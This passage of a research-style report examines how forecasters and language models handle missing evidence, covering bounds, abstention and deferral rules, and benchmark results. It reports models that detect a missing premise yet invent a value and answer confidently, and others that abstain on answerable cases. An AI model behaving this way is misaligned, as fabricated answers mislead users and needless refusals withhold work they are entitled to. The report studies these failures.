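Silence about an event can even raise its probability, though people sometimes claim this without justification. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* recounts how Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional hearing in 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". That follows only if an absence of sabotage was more likely with a plot than without one, and Warren gave no good reason to think so. A corporate case can meet this condition. Suppose 20 of 100 companies plan a sale and their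 lawyers stop them from commenting, while 30% of the other 80 publicly rule one out. Then 24 companies issue a denial and 76 do not, so the lack of a denial raises the probability of a plan from 20% to 26% (20 of 76).

### Bounds

All of these calculations need a figure for r, and sometimes nobody has a defensible one. Manski has spent much of a career on what an analyst can still conclude. The share of trials that succeeded splits into two parts:

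P(success) = P(success | published) × P(published) + P(success | unpublished) × P(unpublished)

The forecaster knows every term except the success rate among unpublished trials, which must lie between 0 and 1. If none of those trials succeeded, the overall success rate is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. If all of them did, it is 40 points higher, or 82%. The width of this range always equals the share of cases that are missing, so more data of the same kind would not narrow it.

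The next step is to check whether the user's conclusion holds across the whole range. Filling every gap in the Slovenian survey with No and then with Yes gives a range from 69.4% to 90.4%. This range is too wide to give the exact share, but it shows that most of the people surveyed supported independence and would vote, without any assumption about the "don't knows". In the drug trials, a user who needs a success rate above 40% can go ahead, but the range doesn't settle whether the rate reaches 50%.

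Ranges this wide are the method's main drawback. The statistician William Cochran, who proposed a related worst-case analysis of surveys with two colleagues in 1954, later judged its values too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly criticizes worst-case bounds on treatment effects because they often include zero, so the analyst cannot say whether the treatment helps or harms.

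Extra assumptions narrow the range, but stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the range. The example below applies this to the 100 trials.

| Assumption about unpublished trials | Share of all trials that succeeded |
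|---|---|
| None | 42% to 82% |
| They succeeded no more often than published trials by companies of the same size | 42% to 65% |
| They succeeded exactly as often as published trials by companies of the same size | 65% |

The middle assumption is fairly safe, since companies seldom hide good news, and it narrows the range by more than 40%. Comparing sources can also narrow the range. Manski imagines three clinicians whose incomplete records put their patients' survival rates at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If all three groups have the same true rate, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%, with the lower limit coming from the widest range.

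A user can also choose sensibly without narrowing the range. One rule Manski favours, minimax regret, is to pick the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose the company can win or lose 100 by betting on a new trial from the same group. Betting would lose 16 on average compared with declining if the success rate is 42%, while declining would give up 64 if it is 82%. Under this rule the company would therefore bet, even though the range includes success rates above and below 50%.

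For a single event that depends on one hidden fact, the bounds are the forecasts under each possible value of that fact, such as the 5% and 95% for Question B. Reporting this range is useful alongside the 50% forecast but would be nearly worthless in place of it.

### When a better-informed person chose the data

Sometimes a person who knew more than the forecaster decided which outcomes anyone would observe. In the standard example, from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail before trial. The court learns whether the defendant would return for their hearing only if the judge releases them, so an algorithm trained on court records learns only from people whom judges chose to release. Similarly, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that banks never observe whether the applicants they turned away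 would have repaid.

An analyst might assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded age, charge and criminal history. This treats the missing outcomes as random among defendants who match on those facts, and it fails if judges acted on facts the data did not record, as they sometimes do. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of bail in Harris County, Texas, describes a judge who granted a personal bond partly because the defendant had been in custody in another jurisdiction, which the court data did not include. The study excluded such cases so that its models would learn from decisions the recorded facts could mostly explain. That is reasonable for studying judges, but a forecaster trained on the cleaned data would have no examples of the cases where it most needs to flag missing evidence.

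A study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around the problem by using cases randomly assigned to judges who differ in leniency, according to the review *Man and machine* (2026). In an invented example, a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and seven fail to return. A lenient judge with a similar caseload releases 90, and 18 fail to return. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, plus 20 more, those 20 account for 11 of the failures, a rate of 55% against 10% for the other 70. If the two groups look the same in the records, the strict judge must have seen something the records lack. We still don't know whether the ten people the lenient judge detained would have returned, so the failure rate for all 100 lies somewhere between 18% and 28%.

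More court records of the same kind would not fix this, because every method for filling in the missing outcomes relies on assumptions that nobody can verify, as *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes. Even the leniency comparison assumes that the two judges agree on which defendants are safest.

A person who has seen more evidence than a forecaster may still make worse predictions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large American city where judges receive an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. It compares each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. Good and bad judges used the recorded facts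 in much the same way, so Angelova and colleagues attribute the difference to how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. An AI forecaster that says "the judge may know something I don't" would often be right, but in most courtrooms the user would gain little by following the judge.

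### Which gaps a forecaster can recognise

To recognise a gap, a forecaster needs some reason to expect evidence it does not have. The forecaster in the drug example could calculate a range only because it knew that companies had run 100 trials. With the 60 published results and no trial registry, it would have reported 70% and had no sign that anything was missing.

Scheduled announcements give a forecaster the clearest reason to think it lacks decisive evidence. If a statistics office publishes unemployment figures on Friday, a forecaster on Wednesday can be nearly certain that decisive evidence will soon exist, and officials may already have it. The inference is almost as easy when a process is known to be secret. Juries deliberate and companies negotiate mergers in private, so a forecaster can infer that a decision may already exist, as with the regulator's letter.

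Other gaps are visible in the inputs themselves. A form may have an empty field for the defendant's previous address, or a trial registry may list a study as completed with no results attached. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models were poor at noticing deleted text but improved substantially when a placeholder showed where it had been. People often overlook missing information too. Noticing the absence of a document that would normally be there takes more background knowledge, because nothing marks its place. For example, a forecaster must know that companies of this kind usually file accounts by June to recognize that a July search returning none is odd.

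A forecaster has no such starting point when the evidence comes from a process it has no reason to expect. For example, a chief executive may have told only a spouse about a plan to resign. If 2% of chief executives in similar positions resign without warning, the forecaster can include that rate in its forecast, but it cannot tell which executives have already decided to leave. Flagging every case would repeat the useless warning that something might always be missing. Deliberate concealment is even harder to detect, because a company hiding the planned sale of a division can keep filing its accounts on time, answering reporters and advertising jobs in that division.

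## Selective prediction and deferral: when to withhold a forecast or pass it on

A forecaster that recognises a gap in its evidence could decline to answer or pass the question to someone who knows more. Engineers have studied both options since the 1950s, mostly for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "fraud" and "not fraud". The same rules for declining or deferring apply to a forecaster that has to turn its probability into a Yes or a No. If it puts the probability of Yes at 80%, it would answer Yes and expect to be wrong 20% of the time.

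### Chow's rule

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining to answer (abstaining). C. K. Chow's rule, from papers of 1957 and 1970, is to answer only if the chance of error is below c. For yes-or-no questions, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes this as answering Yes when the probability of Yes is above 1 − c, answering No when it is below c, and abstaining in between. If c is 0.2, the forecaster answers Yes above 80% and No below 20%. It doesn't need to know whether the right figure is 88% or 96%, because both lead to Yes. If c is above 0.5, it never abstains, because even a pure guess has an average penalty of only 0.5.

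Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 95% or 5% on 50 of 100 questions, 85% or 15% on 30, and 50% on the other 20. If it answers everything, it should expect 17 errors (2.5 + 4.5 + 10). With c at 0.2, it answers 80 questions and expects 7 errors, so its error rate falls from 17% to 8.75%. With c at 0.1, it answers only 50 questions, and the error rate falls to 5%.

Selective prediction means answering only some cases to lower the average loss on those answered. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call the share of cases answered "coverage" and the average loss on them "risk". A user can set a limit on risk and ask for the largest coverage within it, a version of the problem that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses. El-Yaniv and Wiener give a limit of 2% as an example. The forecaster above could meet that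 limit only by withholding answers to all 100 questions, since even its most confident answers are wrong 5% of the time.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also ask when a classifier can avoid errors altogether. Their method keeps every candidate rule that fits the past data and answers only where all the rules agree. With a finite list of candidates, the share of cases it must refuse shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of past examples. But the guarantee assumes that the inputs determine the answer. This assumption fails in the sealed-letter case, because two drugs with identical public files can receive opposite decisions.

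### Why confidence is the wrong test

Suppose ten of the 20 questions at 50% are coin tosses and the other ten are drug decisions in sealed letters. The expected error is 50% on all 20, so with c at 0.2 the forecaster abstains on every one. Moving the threshold doesn't separate the two kinds of question, because their probabilities are equal. A benchmark that only counted abstentions would not show whether a forecaster could tell them apart.

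The threshold also misses cases where the forecaster is fairly confident. If the public evidence supports an 85% chance that a drug will be approved, the forecaster answers Yes without comment, even if the regulator's decision is already in a sealed letter. For the company that stands to win or lose 100 on its bet, reading that letter first would be worth 10.

One way to fix Chow's rule is to let the cost of abstaining vary from case to case, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) does with a cost c(x). If abstaining on the drug sends the user to someone who has read the letter, the cost is about 0.05, that person's error rate. If abstaining on the coin sends the user to someone else who must guess, the cost is 0.5, and nobody gains. This works only because somebody has supplied the fact that a letter exists, since the forecaster's confidence does not help distinguish the two cases.

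### Learning to defer

Deferral means passing a case to another person or system that may know more. In "learning to defer", a system learns from past cases when to do this. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe a system with two parts. A classifier h gives an answer h(x) from the inputs x, and a rejector r decides who answers, with r(x) = 1 meaning that the expert does. If the expert's answer is m and the truth is y, the expected loss is

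L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. So the system pays for the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the expert's mistakes on the cases it passes on. The best policy is to defer whenever the expert's chance of being right, given x, is at least as high as the classifier's. If deferring had a constant cost instead, the problem would reduce to Chow's.

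The table applies this comparison to three questions. The expert has read any letter that exists, and asking the expert carries a penalty of 0.05, equivalent to five percentage points of error.

| Question | Forecaster's expected error | Expert's expected error plus fee | Chow's rule, c = 0.2 | Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at 50% | 50% | 55% | Abstain | Answer |
| Drug at 50%, letter sealed | 50% | 10% | Abstain | Defer |
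| Drug at 85%, letter sealed | 15% | 10% | Answer | Defer |

Deferral treats the coin and the letter differently because it depends on the difference between the forecaster's error rate and that of whoever would take over the forecast. Nobody does better than 50% on the coin, so passing that forecast on would not reduce the error.

To use the rule, the forecaster has to know the expert's error rate on a question without seeing what the expert sees. In Mozannar and Sontag's setup, the expert may have information that the model lacks, for example for privacy reasons. They call deciding when to defer without that information "the hard task". Their model learns from past cases that record the inputs, the expert's answer and the truth. It treats "defer" as one more category, and training rewards it for choosing that category whenever the expert was right.

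Such records can show that people with access to this regulator's letters are right 95% of the time, but not whether the committee has already voted on a particular drug, unless something in the inputs indicates it. If the committee has voted in 80% of such cases and the expert has to guess in the rest, the expert's average accuracy is 86%. The system will then defer on every drug, including the 20% with no letter to read.

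This gets worse when the system deciding whether to defer has only coarse inputs. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies language models that pass cases to experts with a backlog, groups cases by the model's confidence. If the group at 50% confidence contained equal numbers of coins and letters, the expert would be right on 72.5% of the group, so a system given only the confidence level would defer on the coins too. The paper also proves that an efficient learner must keep requesting expert answers even at confidence levels where answering alone would be best. The number of answers it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of cases.

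Another assumption is that the expert's error rate stays the same whatever cases arrive. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Too Much of the Same*. They ran three standard deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer category made up 3.21% of the training images. When the systems deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. They then asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred galaxy images each. People whose images came overwhelmingly from one category were less accurate on that category than people with a balanced set. This hardly matters in the drug example, because reading a letter takes little judgement, but it would matter for an analyst who receives only the questions an AI forecaster found difficult.

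### Passing on evidence instead of the decision

Deferral passes on the whole question, but a user may prefer to keep the decision and receive only the missing evidence. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) consider a system that can show a person extra information on a limited share of cases. They prove that the best policy is to show the information where it has the most value, measured by how much it reduces the person's expected error, as long as that reduction is positive.

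Ranking questions by value of information can give a different order from ranking them by confidence. Suppose the budget allows extra information on two of the three questions in the table. A confidence rule would choose the two questions at 50%, including the coin, for which there is no extra information to show. Ranking by value of information would put the letter on the 50% drug first, with a reduction of 45 points, and the letter on the 85% drug second, with a reduction of 10.

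Giacchetta and colleagues estimate these reductions from cases that some people judged with the information and others judged without it. An organisation could collect such data for a screening test or a routine report, but seldom for a one-off negotiation. Giacchetta and colleagues also prove that a policy built on poor estimates can do worse than never showing any information, though only by a bounded amount.

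Some information is useful only to certain people. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the system therefore chooses an expert and a source of evidence together, before seeing what the source contains. This choice resembles a flag that names both a document and the person who could interpret it.

An expert can also be worth asking despite a poor record. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. A system that must use the answer unchanged might never consult the model, while one that can subtract the bias would. Similarly, an official who had read the letter and always told outsiders the opposite would be wrong 95% of the time, but a forecaster that knew this could be right 95% of the time by reversing the answers.

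### Hidden facts in the records

Deferral systems usually learn from records of people's decisions, which may have depended on facts that nobody wrote down. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) shows how this can lead a system to stop deferring when it should continue. In its example, restated in terms of benefits, all patients look the same in the records, but half have a hidden condition. Patients with the condition gain 2 if treated and 0 if untreated, while the rest gain 0 if treated and 1 if untreated. Physicians can partly detect the condition, so they treat 80% of the patients who have it and 20% of those who don't.

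The physicians achieve an average benefit of 1.2, and treating everyone would achieve 1. But the treated patients in the records gained 1.6 on average, because 80% of them had the condition. An algorithm that assumed all patients would gain as much as the treated ones did would conclude that treating everyone is better than the physicians' decisions by 0.4, when it is worse by 0.2.

Gao and Yin address this by assuming a limit, Γ, on how strongly hidden facts influence the physicians. From the records, the odds of treatment appear to be 1 to 1 for every patient, but the true odds for a patient with the condition are 4 to 1, so Γ is 4 here. Under that limit, treating everyone could be worth as little as 1, which is below 1.2, so the system keeps deferring to the physicians. If the analyst had set Γ at 1.5, the worst case would have been about 1.33, and the system would have made the original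 mistake. As with the bounds on unpublished trials, the answer depends on an assumption that the analyst can't verify from the records alone.

### The broken leg

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of when to override a formula. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula has no term for broken legs, so a sensible person would discard its answer.

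Meehl, a leading advocate of statistical prediction, warned against overriding formulas freely because people find far too many exceptions. A rough calculation shows how much harm this can do. Suppose a formula answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and in 20 of them a fact like the broken leg makes it wrong. On the other 980 it is right 80% of the time. A person who reverses only those 20 answers gains 20 correct ones. If the same person also reverses 100 ordinary answers on a hunch, that spoils 80 correct answers and fixes 20, a loss of 60. The person ends up with 40 fewer correct answers than the formula, despite having spotted every broken leg. Most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied fit this pattern.

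A missing-evidence flag is safer than an override, which replaces a good forecast with a bad one when it is mistaken. A mistaken flag leaves the forecast unchanged and only leads the user to make an unnecessary enquiry. In the example, about 33 mistaken overrides would cancel the benefit of the person's 20 good ones.

But a forecaster has no particular reason to expect a broken leg, just as it has none to expect the chief executive's private plan to resign, so the user has to volunteer the news.

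### Testing whether people know something more

Before deferring to people, an organisation would want to know whether they have useful information that the algorithm lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the algorithm's doesn't settle this, because people who know more can still predict worse. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that doesn't rely on this comparison.

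The test starts by finding pairs of cases with identical inputs, which no algorithm using only those inputs can tell apart. If the human judgments carry no further information about the outcomes, swapping the two judgments within a pair should improve accuracy as often as it reduces it. So the test randomly swaps them in many copies of the data and counts how often the shuffled judgments are as accurate as the real ones. If they rarely are, the people must be using information outside the inputs.

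Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. The physicians admitted 86% of the patients, and their decisions were right 55% of the time, judged by whether the patient later needed urgent treatment, returned to hospital or died. Admitting only the patients who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the serious cases, compared with the physicians' 99%.

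Yet the physicians did know something beyond the inputs. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the two patients' decisions would have made the results worse in 42 pairs and better in only two. In those 42 pairs, the physician had admitted the patient who turned out to need admission and sent the other home. None of the 1,000 shuffled versions of the decisions did as well as the real ones.

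The test shows that physicians have extra information on average, but not which patients it concerns. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same hospital data, sorted 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups, each made up of patients with identical inputs. Most groups had only a handful of members, too few to establish where a physician's opinion helps.

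Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, get around this by using larger groups. They group cases together if no algorithm in a chosen class can predict much of the difference in their outcomes, and check whether human judgments vary with the outcomes within each group. If they do, a simple formula based on the human judgment has a lower squared error than any algorithm in the class. The improvement is at least four times the square of the covariance between judgment and outcome, apart from a small approximation error. For drugs at 50%, with a reader of the letters who is right 95% of the time, the covariance is 0.225 and the improvement is 0.2025, which equals the fall in the Brier score that the letter produced earlier. For coins, the covariance and the improvement are both zero.

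In detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays, people did not beat the algorithms on average, but their judgment could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. It also helped a good deal when several algorithms agreed. Agreement among AI forecasters is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing from their inputs.

Someone could run a similar test on an AI forecaster by grouping resolved questions on which it gave the same probability, then checking whether human forecasts or market prices distinguished the events that happened from those that didn't. A positive result would be ambiguous because the people might have had outside evidence or might have made better use of evidence the AI had already read. Ruling out the second explanation would require questions on which the AI had identical inputs, and no two forecasting questions meet that condition.

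### Four ways to answer

The forecaster can give a bare probability, abstain, defer, or give a probability with a missing-evidence flag. The table shows what a user would receive in each case if the forecaster applied the rules well.

| Output | Coin at 50% | Drug at 50%, letter sealed | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare probability | "50%" | "50%" | Any sign that asking or waiting would help |
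| Abstention | No answer | No answer | The number, and the reason for the silence |
| Deferral | "50%" | The expert's answer | The forecaster's own number, and any answer at all if no expert will reply |
| Probability with a flag | "50%" | "50%, but the regulator has probably decided" | The cost of following up mistaken flags |

When a forecaster abstains, the user may turn down a good bet. A bet that wins 300 or loses 100 is worth taking at 50%, because its expected payoff is 100. Without a forecast, the user might decline it even when it depends on a coin toss, where waiting would bring no further evidence. Chow's rule accounts for this only if c, the penalty for abstaining, reflects the user's stakes, which a general-purpose forecaster seldom knows.

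Deferral is the best of the four when an expert is available and willing, because the user gets the better answer directly. But in the drug example, the people who have read the letter work for the regulator and won't discuss it. An industry analyst would reply, but may know no more than the forecaster. Many of the most important gaps in a forecaster's evidence exist because whoever has the evidence is keeping it private.

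A flag still gives the user a reason to wait or to refuse an insider's bet, and it leaves the other options open. A user who has the probability, and some idea of how far the missing evidence would move it, can apply Chow's rule or the deferral rule with their own penalties. If the forecaster abstains instead, the user can't recover the probability.

A flag only works if someone reads it. If a program acts on the number automatically, the flag has no effect, while an abstention stops the process. A bank that approves loans this way might therefore do better with abstention when a wrong approval costs far more than a delay.

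## Controlled experiments that remove a necessary fact

A forecaster must detect that important evidence is missing before it can flag the gap. Researchers usually test this in language models by starting with a case that the available facts settle, removing one or more of those facts, and checking whether the model still gives a definite answer. For the drug in Question B, they might write a file that includes the regulator's letter, ask the question, then delete the letter and ask again.

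This design is useful because the experimenter knows what is missing and whether it matters, while with a real forecast we may never learn what evidence existed at the time. But the gap is artificial, so a case with a fact removed may not resemble one where the fact was never public. The questions are also mostly about rules, sums or documents rather than the future, so the right response to a gap is usually "can't tell" rather than a probability.

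### Unemployment claims with missing facts

In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report the closest of these experiments to a real decision. They worked with the Colorado agency that decides who qualifies for unemployment benefits, and used its training materials to write 250 questions. In 44% of the questions, the facts were enough to decide. The rest left out one to four facts that the law requires, so the correct answer was "inconclusive". In one example, an employer dismisses a worker for using a controlled substance at work. The outcome depends on five statutory requirements, and the incomplete version omits one of them.

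All the systems received the relevant statutes and official guidance. The table shows how often they answered correctly with a basic prompt, with instructions to answer "inconclusive" when critical facts were missing, and with a checklist method that Afane and colleagues propose.

| System and method | Complete cases | Incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM, basic prompt | 90% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, basic prompt | 84% | 8% |
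| Gemini 3, basic prompt | 90% | 15% |
| GPT 5.2, basic prompt | 85% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, extra instructions | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3, extra instructions | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2, extra instructions | 68% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, checklist | 89% | 89% |

With the basic prompt, the models were especially likely to overlook a single missing fact. NotebookLM and Sonnet 4.5 recognised only 7% of those cases as inconclusive. Most recognition rates stayed below 35% however many facts were missing, although GPT 5.2 reached 70% when four were missing. Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, even though none contained a disqualifying fact.

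The basic prompt probably made this worse, because it asked for a "clear determination" and did not mention that a case might be inconclusive. The extra instructions helped a great deal. With them, GPT 5.2 decided only 10% of the incomplete cases, down from 70%, though its accuracy on the complete cases also fell, from 85% to 68%. Its added caution was selective, since accuracy on the complete cases would have fallen to about 12% if it had become equally reluctant to decide those.

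The checklist method has three steps. First, the model lists everything the law and guidance require for this kind of claim. It then compares the list with the case, quoting the passage that satisfies each item or marking the item as unaddressed. Finally, it reviews those judgments and decides whether any gap could change the outcome. If so, the system answers "inconclusive" and names the missing facts.

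Keeping the steps separate seems to matter. When one step did all three jobs, accuracy fell to 83% on complete cases and 75% on incomplete ones. Afane and colleagues also added instructions about missing information to five established prompting techniques. These flagged 84% to 96% of incomplete cases but got only 50% to 74% of complete cases right. They tested the checklist only on Colorado's rules and on facts they had removed themselves, and they note that real files contain conflicting accounts and ambiguous statements as well as omissions.

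### Gaps that change the answer and gaps that don't

A system that declined to answer whenever a fact was missing would be nearly useless, because real cases are rarely complete. Doctors' scoring rules provide a clean test of whether models can identify which missing facts matter. One rule estimates stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being at least 75, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

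An 80-year-old with high blood pressure already has two points, so the patient is at high risk even if nobody knows whether they have diabetes. But if an 80-year-old has none of the other conditions and diabetes is unknown, the total could be one or two, so we can't tell whether the patient is at high risk. A missing fact matters only if the lowest and highest possible totals fall on different sides of the threshold. Manski's bounds on the drug trials work the same way.

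In *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) wrote 94 cases from 16 such rules and gave them to eight models. They tested each model only on rules it could explain correctly, which rules out ignorance of the rule as the cause of errors. With a simple prompt, the models were right on 93% to 100% of complete cases and 80% to 100% of incomplete cases that were still decidable, but on only 11% to 64% of undecidable cases. GPT-5.2 had the lowest score on undecidable cases, 11%, but asking it to reason step by step raised this to 57%. Of 125 errors that a physician classified, 102 came from assuming a plausible value for the missing item.

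Models and prompts that did better on undecidable cases tended to do worse on decidable ones. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that models change how often they abstain overall instead of judging each case. For example, a prompt encouraging caution raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on undecidable cases from 64% to 86% but lowered its accuracy on decidable ones from 81% to 62%.

Gemini 3 Pro is an exception. The same prompt raised its accuracy on undecidable cases from 43% to 67%, and it still got every decidable case right. Each of these figures is based on about 30 cases at most, and the overall correlation was moderate (−0.45). The results therefore show that asking for more caution often lowers accuracy on decidable cases, but they don't show that models can't distinguish the two kinds of case.

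### Declining when the evidence is sufficient

Joren and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the supplied text contained enough information to answer them. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: small models abstained or made mistakes even when the text was sufficient, while large models answered when they should have abstained.

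That pattern does not hold generally. A second paper, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), found the larger of two related models more reluctant. Both models received 300 claims, each with a mix of the evidence human fact-checkers had used and passages written for other claims. A second condition removed the fact-checkers' evidence and left only the other passages.

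Without the evidence, the smaller model still gave a verdict on 43 claims (14%) and the larger one on 21 (7%). Some of these verdicts may have been reasonable, since 27 of the 43 and 17 of the 21 matched the fact-checkers'. The models may have learned the facts in training or used relevant information in the other passages.

With the evidence restored, the larger model answered "not enough information" on 151 of the 300 claims, although the fact-checkers had done so for only 45. One claim named two men sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men, so the larger model answered "not enough information", while the smaller one accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had. The smaller model was right on 186 claims and the larger one on 156. The larger model may have been at a disadvantage because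 the researchers had developed the prompt using the smaller one.

Automatic safeguards can also cause unnecessary abstention. Pavlíček and colleagues examined 34 claims that their system had wrongly labelled "not enough information". In 33 of them, the model had received all the evidence it needed. It abstained in 15 of these and reached a verdict in the other 18, but software rules meant to catch unsupported answers overturned those verdicts. A forecaster with similar rules could report that evidence is missing when its own searches have already found it.

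### Choosing among the wrong answers

Some of these failures might disappear if every question offered a way to decline. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this with legal citations. Each question originally paired a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case with five statements, one of which correctly described what that case decided. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of 5,314 questions replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case.

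Six ordinary language models still picked a wrong statement in 38% to 86% of the altered questions. Most were cheap models, and Demir ran them with reasoning on but at its lowest setting, so stronger systems might do better. Demir also tested four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong statement in 30% of the altered questions. But it also chose "none" in 26% of the questions that had a correct answer, compared with 4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the ordinary models.

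This caution did very little to reduce wrong answers overall. Demir's figures imply that Jev picked a wrong statement in about 18% of all questions and Gemini in about 19%. The rates are close because Jev made more mistakes when the correct statement was present. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, showed the problem even more clearly before any additional training. It would have ranked first on a test that counted only how often models abstained when the answer was missing, since it picked a wrong statement in only 22% of the altered questions. But it also abstained on 58% of the questions it could have answered.

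Demir got better results by accepting an answer only when Gemini and a decision model chose the same option. Wrong citations fell by about half, from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent for human review despite having a correct answer rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Disagreement was a useful warning, although the two models still sometimes agreed on a wrong citation.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

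Models sometimes identify missing information while reasoning and then ignore the gap in their final answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Models abstained almost every time on one set of unknowable questions, but some almost never did on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were not much better at abstaining than smaller ones.

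Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the versions they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, although they solved more of the answerable problems. Their reasoning often expressed doubt, but they still gave definite answers, sometimes after inventing the missing detail. The researchers suspect that training rewards confident answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally detect that a problem is unsolvable but fail to report it.

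The problem persisted in a later family of reasoning models. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) tested Qwen3 models on parts of AbstentionBench and on similar mathematics problems. One problem asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, giving the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the rate before it. Two of the models responded correctly to only 47% and 48% of the unanswerable questions. Even when the smaller model's output explicitly identified a missing premise, the model made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

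Adding two sentences to the prompt, which asked the model to answer if it could and abstain if it couldn't, raised these scores to 75% and 79%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by at most about two points. Training can also raise abstention. Much of the failure in these models therefore comes from a habit of answering, which is easier to change than an inability to detect that a necessary fact is missing.

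No one seems to have published a rerun of the full AbstentionBench on the leading models of 2026. The nearest substitute is a smaller medical test from July, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026). Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 conversations. One AI judge then rated 6% of Claude Opus 4.8's responses and 28% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's as inappropriately confident, with GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 in between.

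Those rates look much better than the results from 2025, but they may make the models look better than they are. In a sample of 50 responses, AI judges found 24% inappropriate on average, while two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, also a physician, judged 46% inappropriate by majority vote. The deletions were also unreliable, since 14 of the 33 distinct prompts in the sample were still answerable after the cut. A confident response to those prompts was not necessarily a mistake.

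### A field marked "not supplied"

*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) describes an experiment in which a fact was unambiguously missing. The model received a small table of candidates and had to determine whether exactly one qualified. One field that could change the answer read "NOT_SUPPLIED", which the instructions defined as unknown, not false. The model could look up the value with a single tool call.

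Qwen3-32B gave a definite answer without having the value in 33 of 512 responses, or about 6%. Gemma 4 looked it up every time. In one response Bronder quotes, Qwen3-32B wrote that the missing field could affect whether a second candidate qualified, but that it should not count that candidate because it could not confirm a "yes". This amounts to treating the unknown value as a "no". Bronder gives only this example, so we don't know how many of the 33 failures had the same cause.

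The model could use the missing fact once it was supplied. Bronder replayed each of the 33 cases with a value that ruled out the original answer, and the model withdrew its answer every time. A reply of the same length with no information changed none of the answers. Bronder had run each prompt twice, and 29 of the 31 prompts that produced a failure did so only once. A forecaster that flags a gap in one run may therefore overlook it in the next.

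Bronder classified an answer as unsupported if some possible value of the missing field would make it wrong, even if it turned out to be right. In an earlier experiment, 11 of 21 unsupported answers were correct by luck. Checking forecasts against outcomes can miss the same problem. A forecaster that overlooked the regulator's letter and confidently predicted approval would look well informed if the drug was approved.

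### Gaps that nothing marks

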